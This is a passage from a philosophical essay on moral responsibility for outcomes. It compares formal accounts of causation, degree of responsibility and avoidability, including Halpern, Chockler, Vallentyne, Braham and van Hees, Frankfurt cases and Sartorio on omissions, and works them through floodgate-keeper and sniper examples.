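| Halpern-Pearl, 2001 and 2005 | each is a cause | each is a cause |
| Halpern, 2015 | each is a cause | the two together are a cause, and each is part of it |

Halpern thinks both verdicts have some merit. The older versions match the ordinary judgement that each is a cause, while the new one distinguishes two causal structures. He also proves that anything that is part of a cause on the new version is a cause on the older ones, and notes that what people ordinarily call causes are often parts of causes in his sense. The structural thesis can therefore use the new definition and require only that the agent's choice was part of a cause. Both keepers then meet the causal condition in both cases.

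In other cases, the choice of version affects who is a candidate for responsibility. McHugh (2020), in the teaching slides *Moral Responsibility*, describes a senior and a junior officer who both order soldiers to charge, in an attack that turns out to be a war crime. The soldiers follow the senior if the orders conflict, but would have obeyed the junior if the senior had stayed silent. Under the 2005 definition, the junior's order is a cause, because we can suppose that the senior stayed silent. Under the 2015 definition, we have to hold the senior's order fixed, and the junior's order is not even part of a cause, because reversing the senior's order alone would have stopped the attack. The NESS test gives either answer, depending on what the sufficient set can contain. The junior's order is superfluous if the set can contain only the orders the officers gave, but necessary if it can contain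 the fact that the senior did not forbid the charge.

The results also depend on the model. Suppose we add one variable to the both-gates case, which is 1 when the west gate is shut and the east gate is open. The valley now floods if the east gate is shut or the new variable is 1. It still floods in exactly the same circumstances as before. But the new variable was actually 0, and if we hold it there, opening the east gate keeps the valley dry. The east keeper becomes the only cause, and the west keeper is not even part of one. Halpern makes the same change to a forest fire example, and all three versions of the definition then give this result. He regards it as an advantage, because including the variable shows what the modeller cares about.

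This is a problem for a theory of responsibility, since nobody should be able to excuse the west keeper by rewriting an equation. A structural account could require each added variable to stand for a distinct event. If the river reached the east gate first and filled the valley before any water reached the west gate, the new variable would describe a real difference between the keepers, much like the difference between Suzy's rock and Billy's.

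Even a real difference of this kind may not matter morally. McHugh imagines a two-member committee that can pass a motion only if both members vote yes. The chair and the chief executive both vote no in sealed envelopes. The secretary opens the chief executive's envelope first, sees the no and never opens the chair's. The motion fails, and the company goes bankrupt as a result. The chair's unread vote seems to have caused nothing, yet the chair seems as responsible as the chief executive, because the order of opening gave neither of them more power over the result.

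One reply is that the chair is responsible only for trying to defeat the motion. McHugh answers with a third person, who tries to take the chair's place on the committee in order to vote no, and fails. This person also tried to defeat the motion but doesn't seem responsible for its defeat. McHugh proposes instead that agents can be responsible if, for all they knew, they contributed to the outcome. Only the chair meets this condition. A defender of the structural thesis who keeps actual causation as a condition has to say that the chair escapes responsibility for the bankruptcy by luck, as a careless keeper does when it doesn't rain.

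### Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility

On all of these tests, something either is a cause or isn't. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, wanted to express the difference between a voter in an election won 11–0 and one in an election won 6–5. They define an act's degree of responsibility for an outcome as 0 if the act is not a cause, and otherwise as

1/(*k* + 1),

where *k* is the smallest number of changes to other variables after which the outcome depends on the act. They use the 2001 definition of cause.

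With a 6–5 vote, any of the six winning voters could have reversed the result alone, so *k* is 0 and each has degree 1. With an 11–0 vote, five other people have to switch before the result depends on a given voter, so *k* is 5 and each voter has degree 1/6. For the both-gates flood, we have to open the west gate before the flood depends on the east gate, so *k* is 1 for the east keeper and, by symmetry, each keeper has degree 1/2.

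| Case | Changes needed (*k*) | Degree of each person who contributed |
|---|---|---|
| 6–5 vote | 0 | 1 |
| 11–0 vote | 5 | 1/6 |
| 1001–0 vote | 500 | 1/501 |
| five push the car, three are enough | 2 | 1/3 |
| either-gate flood | 0 | 1 |
| both-gates flood | 1 | 1/2 |

These degrees don't add up to a fixed total. They sum to 6 for the six winners of the 6–5 vote, 11/6 for the eleven winners of the 11–0 vote, 2 for the keepers in the either-gate case, and 1 for the keepers in the both-gates case. An agent's degree also doesn't always fall as more people are involved. With forty gates, each keeper would have degree 1 if opening any one gate would have saved the valley, but degree 1/40 if all forty had to be open.

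The number *k* + 1 is the size of the smallest group, including the agent, that could have prevented the outcome by acting differently. Suppose every gate starts shut, opening a gate costs 40, and the flood would cost 1,000. Preventing the flood is then worthwhile if fewer than 25 gates have to be opened, and in exactly those cases 1,000 multiplied by each keeper's degree is greater than 40. The degree is thus the share of the benefit per participant when the smallest group able to prevent the flood does so. This makes it useful for deciding whether the keepers should act together, but how much blame one of them deserves for failing to act is a separate question.

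Chockler and Halpern use the measure to assess how well a system tolerates faults. If a computer system has to reach a certain condition at some point and does so in three of its states, each state has degree 1/3, and the system can survive the failure of any two. The failure of a component with degree 1 would be fatal. Such redundancy is useful in a computer system, but in the both-gates case the harm is redundant, since either shut gate alone would have flooded the valley.

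Halpern calls the formula "admittedly a naive definition" and discusses several alternatives. The degree could fall exponentially, as 1/2^*k*, which would leave each keeper at 1/2 in the both-gates case but reduce each voter in the 11–0 election to 1/32. It could also depend on how many ways an act could become critical. Suppose one voter controls 8 votes, another controls 3, and both support the winner. Under the original formula, the smaller voter has degree 0 if voters must cast all their votes together, because the 8 votes always decide the result. If they can split their votes, the smaller voter's degree is 1/2, because a single change (a 4–4 split by the larger voter) makes the 3 votes decisive. It would still be 1/2 if the smaller voter had 1 vote and the larger had 1,000. With 8 and 3 votes, counting the ways gives 3/8, because only three of the larger voter's eight possible changes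 make the 3 votes critical.

Even Suzy's degree of responsibility for the broken bottle is unsettled. It is 1 if we can hold fixed that Billy's rock misses. If we reject that as unreasonable because Billy has perfect aim, we have to remove his throw instead, and her degree is 1/2.

### Vallentyne's measure

Vallentyne's causal condition for responsibility is that the choice raised the probability of the outcome, and he measures responsibility by the size of the increase. He measures the increase from the probability just before the choice, given that the agent was about to make some autonomous choice. That probability already reflects the agent's disposition to choose one way or the other. If a person was already 90% likely to make a loan and makes it, only the remaining 10 percentage points count as the effect of the choice.

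Suppose each keeper independently had a 10% chance of leaving their gate shut, and both knew this. In the both-gates case, the chance of a flood was 19%, because the chance that both would open their gates was 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. When the east keeper chose to leave hers shut, the chance of a flood rose by 81 percentage points to 100%.

The either-gate case requires another step. Her choice raises the chance of a flood from 1% to 10%, which is the chance that the west gate will also stay shut. The west keeper's choice then raises it from 10% to 100%, which is a matter of luck from her point of view. Vallentyne divides such luck in proportion to what produced the risk. Her choice produced nine of the ten percentage points of risk, so she is also assigned nine tenths of the luck, or 81 points. Adding the original 9 points makes her 90% responsible. If *p* is each keeper's chance of leaving the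 gate shut, her share of responsibility is 1 − *p* in the either-gate case and (1 − *p*)² in the both-gates case.

| Each keeper's chance of leaving the gate shut | Either-gate case | Both-gates case |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 81% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 90% | 10% | 1% |

For reliable keepers, the difference in responsibility between the two floods is much smaller on Vallentyne's measure than on Chockler and Halpern's, which gives 1 and 1/2. But Vallentyne's measure also makes an unreliable keeper far less responsible than a conscientious one who lapses once, which seems backwards. Vallentyne accepts that an agent gains little responsibility by choosing as she was always likely to, because a person's initial dispositions are a matter of luck. He adds that earlier choices count too. In his example, someone must press a button 32 times in a row to win $1,000, and is 90% likely to press it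 each time. No single press changes the chance of winning much, but that chance was only about 3% at the start, so a player who wins is largely responsible for winning. Likewise, a keeper who became lazy through years of small choices may be largely responsible for the flood. A keeper who was lazy from the start has an excuse on this account, though Vallentyne would still allow us to criticise her character.

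He could avoid the problem by comparing against the outcome's probability if the agent made no choice at all. But this would treat people as equally responsible even if a congenital disorder made one of them much less able to resist temptation. Worse, it would imply that neither keeper is responsible for anything. A keeper who fainted would also leave her gate shut, so choosing to leave it shut would not raise the chance of a flood.

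Timing also matters on Vallentyne's measure. Suppose in the both-gates case the east keeper locks her gate shut at midnight, and the west keeper decides an hour later. By then the flood is certain, so the west keeper bears no responsibility for it, even if she knew nothing about the lock. Chockler and Halpern's measure still gives her 1/2, because the flood depends on the two gates in the same way whoever decides first. Vallentyne's result seems right if she knew about the lock, since she had no reason to spend 40 on a hopeless effort. It seems less right if she didn't know, because her decision was then no better than it would have been at midnight.

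### Should responsibility shrink as more people join in?

Suppose two people shoot a victim at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Under Chockler and Halpern's formula, each shooter's degree of responsibility is 1/2. If each was 1% likely to shoot, the chance of the death beforehand was 1.99%, and Vallentyne holds each responsible for the increase to 100%. He denies that this counts the death twice. Both increases, of about 98 points each, concern the same death and are measured from the situation just before each shooter chose, so they should not be added together.

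His measure also shrinks as the group grows, though less quickly. With ten such shooters, each one's responsibility is about 90%, and with a hundred it is about 37%, compared with 10% and 1% on Chockler and Halpern's formula. His measure would shrink much faster if the shooters were more likely to fire. If ten shooters were each 50% likely to fire, each one's responsibility would be about 0.1%.

Hiller and Heitzig object to this consequence. To measure responsibility for climate change, they adopt Vallentyne's idea that causes raise probabilities, but they generally refuse to assign probabilities to what other agents will do. Otherwise each member of a firing squad could escape responsibility for killing an innocent prisoner by pointing out that the others were almost certain to fire. Vallentyne can reply that each soldier remains responsible for intending to kill the prisoner and for firing.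 This preserves the judgement that each soldier did something terrible but leaves hardly anyone responsible for the death.

Chockler and Halpern have an easier defence, because they don't claim to measure moral responsibility. Their definitions deliberately leave out intentions and alternative courses of action. They say Truman was partly responsible for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but that judging the morality of his decision would also require considering what else he could have done. Braham and van Hees, whom McHugh quotes, likewise hold that degrees of responsibility depend on initiative, authority, gain and voluntariness as well as causal contribution. On this view, a low degree of causation in a large group is one of several considerations, and a soldier's intention could outweigh it.

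Some evidence suggests that the responsibility people ordinarily assign shrinks in a similar way. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) reports that Chockler and Halpern's measure matches, at least qualitatively, how people allocate responsibility. Halpern cites experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in support, but also later work by Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado, which found that people consider how many ways an act could become critical. These findings support the measure as a description of people's judgements, but they don't show that the judgements are right, since people might feel less responsible in a crowd only because it is comfortable.

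The case for shrinkage is better when there is a fixed cost to divide. If the farmers are owed 1,000 for the both-gates flood, the two keepers could reasonably pay 500 each, and forty keepers in the same position could reasonably pay 25 each. But the two keepers in the either-gate case could also reasonably pay 500 each, although each has degree 1. The size of each share depends on how many people have to pay, which isn't a measure of how responsible any of them was for the flood.

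## When was an outcome avoidable for the agent?

To say that a keeper could have avoided the flood can mean at least three things. The strictest is that she had an option that would have kept the valley dry whatever the other keeper did. Let *s* stand for an option of the agent's, *t* for a combination of choices by everyone else, and *A* for the bad outcome. The outcome was avoidable in this sense if

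∃*s* ∀*t*: *A* does not occur when the agent chooses *s* and the others choose *t*.

An outcome is avoidable for the agent if the agent has an option that ensures it does not occur, whatever the others choose. The same option must work in every case, so the agent doesn't need to guess what the others will do.

A weaker reading requires only an option that would have made the outcome less likely. A third reading requires an option that would have kept the agent from contributing to the outcome, even if the outcome had still occurred. An agent contributes in this sense if its choice passes the NESS test.

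| The east keeper had an option that... | Either-gate case | Both-gates case |
|---|---|---|
| prevents the flood whatever the west keeper does | yes | no |
| makes the flood less likely | yes, unless the west gate was certain to be open | yes, unless the west gate was certain to stay shut |
| keeps her from contributing | yes | yes |

The last entry holds because, if she had opened her gate and the west gate had stayed shut, the high river and the shut west gate would have been enough to cause the flood, and her open gate would have had no part in it.

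The strictest reading is too strict even for ordinary cases. Suppose that in the both-gates case the west keeper opens her gate while the east keeper stays at her card game. The valley floods only because of the east keeper, yet she had no option that guaranteed a dry valley, since the west keeper might have stayed in bed. Nobody would accept that as an excuse. An obvious repair is to ask whether she could have prevented the flood given what the other keeper actually did. She could have, but in the original both-gates case this test excuses each keeper because the other's gate was shut.

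The second and third readings can also give very different results. Let *q* be the chance that the west gate is open. In the either-gate case, the east keeper lowers the chance of a flood by 1 − *q* if she opens her gate, and lowers the chance that she contributes to one by the same amount. In the both-gates case, opening her gate lowers the chance of a flood from 1 to 1 − *q*, but lowers the chance that she contributes from 1 to 0. If the west gate is open one night in ten, she can then lower the chance of a flood only to 0.9, but she can still make sure that she doesn't contribute to it.

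### Avoidance potential

The third reading is central to the theory that Braham and van Hees built on their three conditions. They describe a situation as a game, which lists the players, each player's options and the outcome of every combination of options. It also includes the players' preferences and a rule for deciding which combinations rational players might reach. One such rule selects the Nash equilibria, the combinations in which no player would gain by changing only their own choice.

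Their agency condition is easy to meet. A choice is autonomous if the agent can reason from ends to means and chooses consistently, so even a driver who hands over his car at gunpoint chooses autonomously. The causal condition is the NESS test, applied to the options that players chose. The third condition uses what they call the avoidance potential of an option. They consider every combination of the others' choices that belongs to at least one equilibrium, and count those in which an agent who takes the option does not contribute to the outcome. An agent is responsible for an outcome if it contributed and had a reasonable option with a higher avoidance potential than the one it chose.

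The number of combinations to check depends on what the keepers care about. If each cares only about her own losses and would lose nothing in a flood, the only equilibrium has both gates shut, so a shut west gate is the only possibility to consider. If each wants to minimize the total loss, the either-gate case has equilibria in which one gate is open and the other shut, and the both-gates case has one equilibrium with both gates open and another with both shut. The west gate might therefore be open or shut, so each option has two combinations to check.

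| Each keeper cares about | Case | Avoidance potential of leaving the gate shut | Avoidance potential of opening it |
|---|---|---|---|
| her own losses | either-gate | 0 | 1 |
| her own losses | both-gates | 0 | 1 |
| total losses | either-gate | 1 | 2 |
| total losses | both-gates | 0 | 2 |

Opening the gate scores higher in every row. If it was also reasonable to ask this of the keepers, both are responsible for both floods. Braham and van Hees do not turn the scores into degrees of responsibility, though they think the scores would be a natural basis for doing so. A plain count also gives a remote possibility the same weight as a likely one. *Formalizing the Causal Conditions for Moral Responsibility* (Beckers 2019) instead summarises the later, published version of the theory in terms of likelihood. On this version, the agent must have believed that some reasonable alternative was less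 likely to contribute to the outcome.

In Braham and van Hees's case of two snipers, the death was avoidable for the first sniper only on the third reading. Both snipers fired at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed the victim. The second sniper was set on firing whatever the first one did, so the first could neither have saved the victim nor made the death less likely. Braham and van Hees hold the first sniper responsible because he could have held his fire and had no part in the death. They consider only what the other sniper might have done, so a sniper's own overwhelming wish to kill doesn't excuse him.

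Their definition conflicts with their own judgment about another of their examples. A woman wants to go to a wedding with two friends. One has concert tickets and won't come, and the other will come only if all three go, so she ends up at the cinema with the second friend. Braham and van Hees think she can rightly blame herself for missing the wedding, but they find it counterintuitive to hold her responsible for the three of them not being there together, since going together was never feasible. Under their definition, however, she is responsible for that too, because her absence was enough to keep the three from being there together, and if she had gone, she would have had no part in preventing it.

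Her case has the same structure as the first sniper's. One absence is enough to spoil the party and one bullet is enough to kill, and someone else was certain to stay away or to shoot. Anyone who wants to hold the sniper responsible but excuse the wedding guest needs a difference other than how the outcome depends on what people do, perhaps that he killed someone while she merely stayed away.

### Reasonable options

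In Braham and van Hees's theory, an alternative counts only if it is "eligible", meaning that it would have been reasonable to demand it. If a robber steals a car and later uses it in a raid that injures people, the car's owner isn't responsible for the injuries, because resisting the robber would have risked his life. They also want to distinguish a Sunday drive for pleasure from an equally long drive to take a woman in labour to hospital, although both emit the same amount of carbon. Criminal law similarly requires that the accused had a "reasonable opportunity to avoid" what they did, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities*.

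Braham and van Hees leave the question of which options are reasonable to a further moral theory, and they allow the answer to depend on what the others actually do. In the both-gates case, the west gate was shut, so opening the east gate would have wasted 40. If nobody can reasonably demand a useless sacrifice, the east keeper had no eligible alternative, and by the same argument neither did the west keeper.

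But neither could see the other's gate. It seems fairer to ask whether opening was worth the sacrifice at the time. Judged by expected losses, it was worth it if the other gate had more than a 4% chance of being open, since 4% of 1,000 is 40. The first sniper has no such complaint, because holding his fire would not have deprived him of anything he was entitled to keep.

### The overgrazed pasture

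Braham and van Hees apply the theory to Hardin's tragedy of the commons. Herders share a pasture, and each does better by grazing more animals whatever the others do, so they all overgraze and ruin it. No herder could have saved the pasture alone. Under the theory, someone is still responsible, provided that each herder had a reasonable way of cutting back that would have ended his contribution.

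The proof starts from a smallest group of herders whose unrestrained grazing was enough to ruin the pasture. Every member contributed, because the group would not have been enough without him. Unrestrained grazing by all the others is the only equilibrium possibility, so the avoidance potential is 0 for his own unrestrained grazing and 1 for cutting back. Every member is therefore responsible, and if each herder belongs to some such group, all of them are.

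Suppose five herders graze ten cows each, and 30 cows are enough to ruin the pasture. Any three herders form a smallest group that can ruin it, so all five are responsible if they could reasonably have cut back. This conclusion depends on the assumption that cutting back would end a herder's contribution. If no family can live on fewer than five cows, a herder can still end his contribution by keeping only five, because his five and two neighbours' twenty make 25, and three neighbours reach 30 without him.

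On a poorer pasture, 25 cows might be enough to cause ruin. If the herder cuts his herd in half, he still contributes, because his five cows and two neighbours' twenty are enough to ruin the pasture and the twenty alone are not. He has no reasonable option that would end his contribution, so the theory excuses him for grazing all ten of his cows, and it excuses the other four herders for the same reason. This is hard to believe, since the poorer pasture needed restraint more. The theory gives this result because it ignores how much each herder contributes.

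### Frankfurt's case

All three readings assume that a responsible agent had some alternative. The usual statement of this assumption is the principle of alternative possibilities: a person is morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate possibilities and moral responsibility*, argued that the principle is false because something can make an act unavoidable without bringing it about.

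In Frankfurt's example, quoted in *Frankfurt's compatibilist theory of free will*, a man called Black wants Jones to perform a certain action but would rather not reveal his involvement. Black waits until Jones is about to make up his mind. He will intervene only if it becomes clear that Jones is going to decide on something else, and he is excellent at judging this. Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing. Jones could not have done otherwise, but he seems as responsible as he would have been without Black, because Black's readiness to intervene had no influence on what he did.

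The same thing can happen in the either-gate case. Suppose the west gate is shut, the east gate starts open, and the keeper pulls the lever to close it because she has a grudge against the farmers. A landowner who also wants the flood is watching, and would have closed the gate by remote control if the keeper had left it open. None of her options would have kept the valley dry or made the flood less likely. But she could have left the gate for the landowner to close, so the third reading is still true of her.

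Frankfurt's own example is harder for the third reading, because Black would have made Jones act by making him decide to. The defender can say that a decision Black forced on Jones would not have been Jones's own contribution. Buckareff's argument about direct manipulation supports this, since he holds that a person doesn't really decide if someone else steers their deliberation. But it is less clear that Jones could have *chosen* to avoid contributing, if Black would have stepped in before Jones chose anything. Storrs-Fox (2025) notes in *Inability, fallibility, and the positive case for PAP* that it is still disputed whether such examples refute the principle.

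### Van Inwagen's principles of possible prevention

Peter van Inwagen replied to Frankfurt in 1978 by turning from what people do to what results from it. He thought people normally hold one another responsible for results anyway. Whiteley (1992), in *The Requirement of Alternative Possibilities for Moral Responsibility*, sets out two principles of his for results:

- A person is responsible for a particular event only if they could have prevented it.
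- A person is responsible for a state of affairs only if it obtains and they could have prevented it from obtaining.

Van Inwagen needs both principles because he treats an event's actual causes as part of what makes it that event. On this view, a flood that begins when the keeper pulls the lever is a different event from one that begins when the landowner uses the remote control. The keeper could have prevented the first flood, so her case is no counterexample to the first principle. In the both-gates case, each keeper could also have prevented the particular flood that occurred, since a flood with only the west gate shut would have been a different event.

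This comes very close to the third reading, but it relies on a way of counting floods that would mean little to the farmers. They mind that the valley is under water, which is a state of affairs. With the landowner in the background, the keeper could not have prevented that, so the second principle implies that she isn't responsible for it. A later version, quoted in *Reply to van Inwagen*, applies to facts and requires only that the agent was "once" able to act so that the fact would not have obtained.

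The word "once" covers people who make themselves unable to prevent an outcome. Van Inwagen (2025), in *Free Will and Moral Responsibility*, describes an ambulance driver who is sent to 778 Dowling Street but races to 78 Downing Street, and the patient dies. The driver had taken so much methamphetamine that he couldn't have kept an unfamiliar address in mind for more than two minutes. He couldn't go to the right place, but he had taken the drug voluntarily, knowing its effects. A keeper who drinks herself unconscious in the afternoon is in the same position when the river rises.

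Van Inwagen now concedes that the principle of alternative possibilities is open to Frankfurt's counterexamples, even when he revises it to cover the driver. He instead uses an argument about advice to link fault to ability. If a bad state of affairs is somebody's fault, there is something that person should have done and didn't. If she should have done it, then "You should do it" would have been the right answer had she asked what to do. But that answer is right only if she was able to do it. So the bad state of affairs is her fault only if she was able, at some point, to act otherwise.

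He tests the argument with a Frankfurt-style story. Henry has promised to feed a cat but accepts an invitation to Camp David, and the cat starves. A neurosurgeon called Nellie wanted him to go and would have reversed his decision if he had decided to stay. Van Inwagen thinks "Stay at home and feed the cat" was not the right advice for Henry, since he couldn't have followed it.

As he tells the story, though, Nellie would act only after Henry decided to stay. Henry could have made that decision, so "Decide to stay" was advice he could follow. If Nellie had then changed his mind for him, the cat's death would have been her doing. The argument from advice requires an alternative, but not that the alternative would have saved the cat. Its requirement is therefore weaker than those of the two principles of prevention, and both keepers in the both-gates case can satisfy it.

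### Outcomes that were going to happen anyway

In *The Inevitable*, Fischer and Ravizza (1992) deny that responsibility for an outcome requires that the agent could have prevented it. In their main example, Sam plans to kill a mayor. His friend Jack has secretly put a device in Sam's brain that would make him go through with it if he showed any sign of wavering. Sam kills the mayor without wavering, so the device does nothing. They think Sam is responsible for the fact that the mayor was killed, although he could not have prevented it.

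They contrast Sam with Joan, who sees a missile that somebody else has already launched at Washington. She can't keep it from hitting the city, but she deflects it to a less populous district. Joan may be responsible for which district the missile hits, but it seems wrong to hold her responsible for its hitting Washington at all. Neither she nor Sam could have prevented the outcome, so something else must explain why only Sam seems responsible.

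Fischer and Ravizza look for the explanation in what actually led to the outcome. For the agent to be responsible, the process that led to the action must have been able to respond to some reason to act differently, as ordinary deliberation can. The outcome must also be sensitive to the action. To test this, we suppose that the agent acts differently, and we leave out any event that did not occur but would have started another route to the outcome. Jack's device never intervened, so we leave its intervention out, and the mayor survives if Sam doesn't fire. The missile was in flight, so we keep it in, and Washington is hit whatever Joan does. Fischer and Ravizza also require that the agent did not act solely because the outcome seemed inevitable.

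Robert Heinaman, whose account Fischer and Ravizza criticise, anticipated an objection from van Inwagen's side that Sam can't be responsible for the fact that either he shot the mayor unaided or he shot the mayor because of Jack's device, any more than he can be responsible for the fact that either he shot the mayor or grass is green. Fischer and Ravizza answer that if we give Sam other reasons and leave out the device's intervention, the first statement can become false, while the second stays true because grass is still green.

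In another of Fischer and Ravizza's cases, Charlie and Betty shoot a president at the same moment, and neither knows about the other. Betty's bullet is as real as Joan's missile, and if we count it when judging Charlie, the president dies whatever he does. Each shooter would then be excused because of the other. Fischer and Ravizza call this "manifestly implausible" and set Betty's shot aside when they judge Charlie. Setting the other agent's act aside also makes each keeper responsible in a case where both pull levers to close open gates.

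They need to limit what can be set aside, because setting the missile aside when judging Joan would make her responsible after all. They allow this only where two separate causal routes both operate and lead to the same event, and they admit that joint responsibility needs more work.

### Braham and van Hees on Frankfurt

Braham and van Hees consider the first sniper's case similar to that of Frankfurt's Jones, since the sniper could not have prevented the death. They hold him responsible because he could have avoided being a cause of it, and they explain this without Frankfurt's ideas about the structure of a person's will. But the second sniper fires whatever happens, while Black acts only if Jones is not going to do what Black wants. The 2009 version of their theory sets aside conditional plans like Black's because the NESS test gives the wrong result for them. If an assassin was ready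 to shoot only if the victim had not been poisoned, the test would count him as a cause of death even when the victim had been poisoned and he never fired.

In the version published in *Mind* in 2012, Braham and van Hees apply the theory to Frankfurt's example. They see nothing in Frankfurt's discussion that rules out complete information, in which case Jones would know what Black can do. Beckers objects that the whole literature treats Jones's ignorance as crucial. Fischer's summary of the examples in *Responsibility and Control* supports Beckers, since it says the agent doesn't know about the factors that would have stopped him.

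Beckers also argues that a game can't represent the causes in such a case. In his example, Jones hates a patient and injects a drug that he knows will set off a fatal allergic reaction. Smith, hidden behind a curtain, would have shot the patient if Jones had not given the injection. The equations are:

- *Death* = *Reaction* or *Shot*
- *Reaction* = *Injection*
- *Shot* = not *Injection*

The patient dies whatever Jones does. When the case is modelled as a game, no choice of his is needed to make the death certain, so by the NESS test he didn't contribute to it. Beckers repairs the test by applying it to each link in a chain. The injection was enough for the reaction and the reaction was enough for the death, so by the repaired test Jones did contribute.

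The repair also implies that Jones would have contributed to the death either way, because withholding the injection would have been enough for Smith's shot, and the shot enough for the death. The third reading would then excuse him. Beckers avoids this by using the chances as the agent saw them. Jones knew nothing about Smith and believed that the patient would live if he withheld the injection.

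Joan's case has the same equations as Jones's. The missile hits one district of Washington if she deflects it and another if she doesn't, so it hits the city either way. The pattern of dependence alone therefore can't explain why Jones seems responsible for the death but Joan doesn't seem responsible for the strike on the city. Two other differences might explain this. Joan knew that the outcome was inevitable, and the missile was already in flight, whereas Smith never fired.

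The two explanations lead to different verdicts if Jones has noticed Smith and gives the injection anyway, out of hatred. Under Beckers's test, he now has an excuse for the death, because he expects to contribute to it whatever he does. On Fischer and Ravizza's account, he is still responsible, since Smith's shot never occurred and Jones had a reason of his own. Their answer is better here, because noticing Smith shouldn't excuse Jones for killing a patient out of hatred.

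Joan's case is less clear if she wrongly thinks the missile would otherwise land in the sea and steers it into Washington. She is responsible for the strike by Beckers's test, but still not by Fischer and Ravizza's. She did what a mass murderer would do, but the missile would have hit Washington even if she had done nothing.

### What remains of avoidability

The cases are consistent with the third reading, with one change. When we ask whether the agent had an option on which they would not have contributed, we have to ignore backups that never came into play. Jones could then have avoided contributing to the patient's death by withholding the injection, whether or not he knew about Smith, and Sam could have avoided contributing to the mayor's death by not firing. We still count the missile, so the change does not give Joan such an option.

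In Sam's case, this is a real concession to Frankfurt. Jack's device would have intervened at the first sign of wavering, so Sam could not have held his fire. Saying that he had the option if we leave out the device tells us something about how he came to shoot, but van Inwagen could fairly deny that it describes an ability. The case of the keeper with the landowner behind her requires no such concession, because she actually could have left the lever alone.

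The third reading also seems to favor people who avoid contributing to a bad outcome over those who risk contributing in order to prevent it. Suppose a board of five can flood the valley by three votes, and four members want to. The fifth can vote no, or she can bargain. Bargaining gives her a 10% chance of talking the others out of it, but only if she promises to vote with them should she fail. If she bargains, fails and votes yes, she has contributed to a flood that she did more than anyone to prevent. If she had chosen to vote no instead, the flood would have been certain, but she would have been much less likely to contribute to it. She is excused on the second reading but not on the third.

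This objection is weaker if we distinguish outcome responsibility from blame. She is responsible for the flood but has a justification, like a keeper who lets an empty valley flood to save a town. This distinction does not help the second reading with the snipers, because that reading implies that neither sniper is responsible for the death if each was certain to fire.

The third condition of the structural thesis should therefore require only that the agent had another reasonable option on which its own choice would not have contributed to the outcome, even if that option would not have prevented the outcome. Both keepers in the both-gates case meet this weaker condition if it was reasonable to ask each to open a gate, even though neither could have kept the valley dry alone.

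## Is failing to prevent harm the same as causing it?

On the night of the flood, both keepers left their gates shut. This was an omission, meaning not doing something one could have done. In the causal model, *E* is 0 whether the east keeper pulled a lever to shut her gate or played cards beside a gate that was already shut. An account that relies only on the equations therefore treats shutting the gate and leaving it shut as the same. Yet many people think it is worse to flood a valley than to let it flood. And if there is no difference, everyone who could have reached the lever might be responsible.

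### Can an absence cause anything?

The case for counting omissions as causes rests on counterfactual dependence. In the either-gate case, the valley would have stayed dry if the east keeper had opened her gate. Likewise, a drought depends on the absence of rain, and a baby's death can depend on its mother's failure to feed it. *The Causal and the Moral* (Sartorio 2003) gives the last two examples and notes that most philosophers accept causation by omission.

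The argument against treating omissions as causes is that no process connects an omission to the harm. In a shooting, the bullet connects the gun to the victim. But suppose a keeper plays cards when he should be opening a floodgate, and the river floods. We can trace the flood back to water, rain and a closed gate, but not to any process that began with the keeper that night. Some philosophers have concluded that omissions never cause anything and so never make anyone responsible for an outcome.

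This argument rules out too much, because shutting a gate also works through an absence. Pulling the lever closes the channel that would have carried the water away, and the valley floods because the water can't drain. Anyone who denies that absences can be causes must therefore deny that a keeper who shuts an open gate causes the flood. Sartorio cites a similar argument by Jonathan Schaffer, that without causation by omission there would be far less ordinary causation than we think.

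The search for a connecting process can also wrongly start from what the agent did rather than what the agent failed to do. In one of Sartorio's examples, someone has been poisoned and needs an antidote within a second, but gets a placebo. The person dies because nobody gave the antidote, and giving the placebo matters only because it ruled out giving the antidote. Likewise, the keeper's failure to open the gate may still have caused the flood, even though the card game didn't.

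### The drowning child and the sharks

Even if omissions can be causes, they may not be causes under the same conditions as actions. Fischer and Ravizza devised the standard test case, in which John sees a child drowning, believes he could easily save him, and stays on the beach out of laziness. The child drowns. John doesn't know that sharks in the water would have attacked him before he reached the child.

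Most philosophers think John is responsible for deciding not to try to save the child, but not for the child's death. Sartorio suggests that anyone who doubts this should imagine adding a wall of rocks, a net and other obstacles, each enough to stop him. Like John, Sam could not have prevented the death in his case, because Jack's device would have made him shoot the mayor if he had not done so on his own. Yet Sam seems responsible for the mayor's death.

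Fischer, in *Responsibility and Failure*, took this as evidence of a basic asymmetry. People can be responsible for an action even if they could not have done otherwise, but they can be responsible for an omission only if they could have done what they omitted, which is van Inwagen's principle of possible action. Whiteley explains that Fischer and Ravizza applied it to both good and bad conduct. In their example, Bonnie decides not to rob a driver with a flat tyre, but a gang protecting the driver would have stopped her anyway. She may be responsible for not trying to rob him, but not for the fact that she didn't rob him.

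Sartorio accepts an asymmetry but rejects this version of it. Suppose a woman negligently released the sharks yesterday. Today she sees the child drowning and stays ashore because a rescue would be hopeless. She could not have saved him, but she seems responsible for failing to. Van Inwagen's drugged ambulance driver was in a similar position, and van Inwagen could reply that the driver was once able to avoid being in that position. Sartorio rules out this reply by supposing that someone else would have released the sharks if the woman hadn't, so she could never have made the rescue possible.

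### Sartorio's causal explanation

Sartorio explains the difference between John and Sam with two claims. The first is her principle that responsibility for an act or omission passes to what it causes, and she adds that it passes to outcomes only in this way. The second is that an action can cause an outcome that would have happened anyway, but an omission cannot. John is responsible for staying ashore, but staying ashore did not cause the death, so he is not responsible for the death. The woman is responsible for it because she caused it by releasing the sharks.

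To support the claim about causes, Sartorio compares ways of being involved in a death that nobody could have prevented. If a train is heading for someone and I switch it to a side track that rejoins the main line before it reaches them, I do not seem to cause the death. But I do seem to cause a death if I fire the fatal shot just before an assassin would have fired, or if I remove a shield that was protecting the victim from the assassin, even if someone else would have removed it. According to Sartorio, this is because shooting creates a new threat and removing the shield promotes an existing one, while switching the train only redirects a threat. Omissions neither create nor promote threats, so an omission is like switching the train when the threat would have killed the victim anyway. A mother who could have fed her baby but didn't still causes its death, because the baby would have lived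 if she had fed it.

We can use the case of the landowner with the remote control to directly compare shutting a gate with leaving it shut. Suppose the west gate is shut and one open gate would save the valley.

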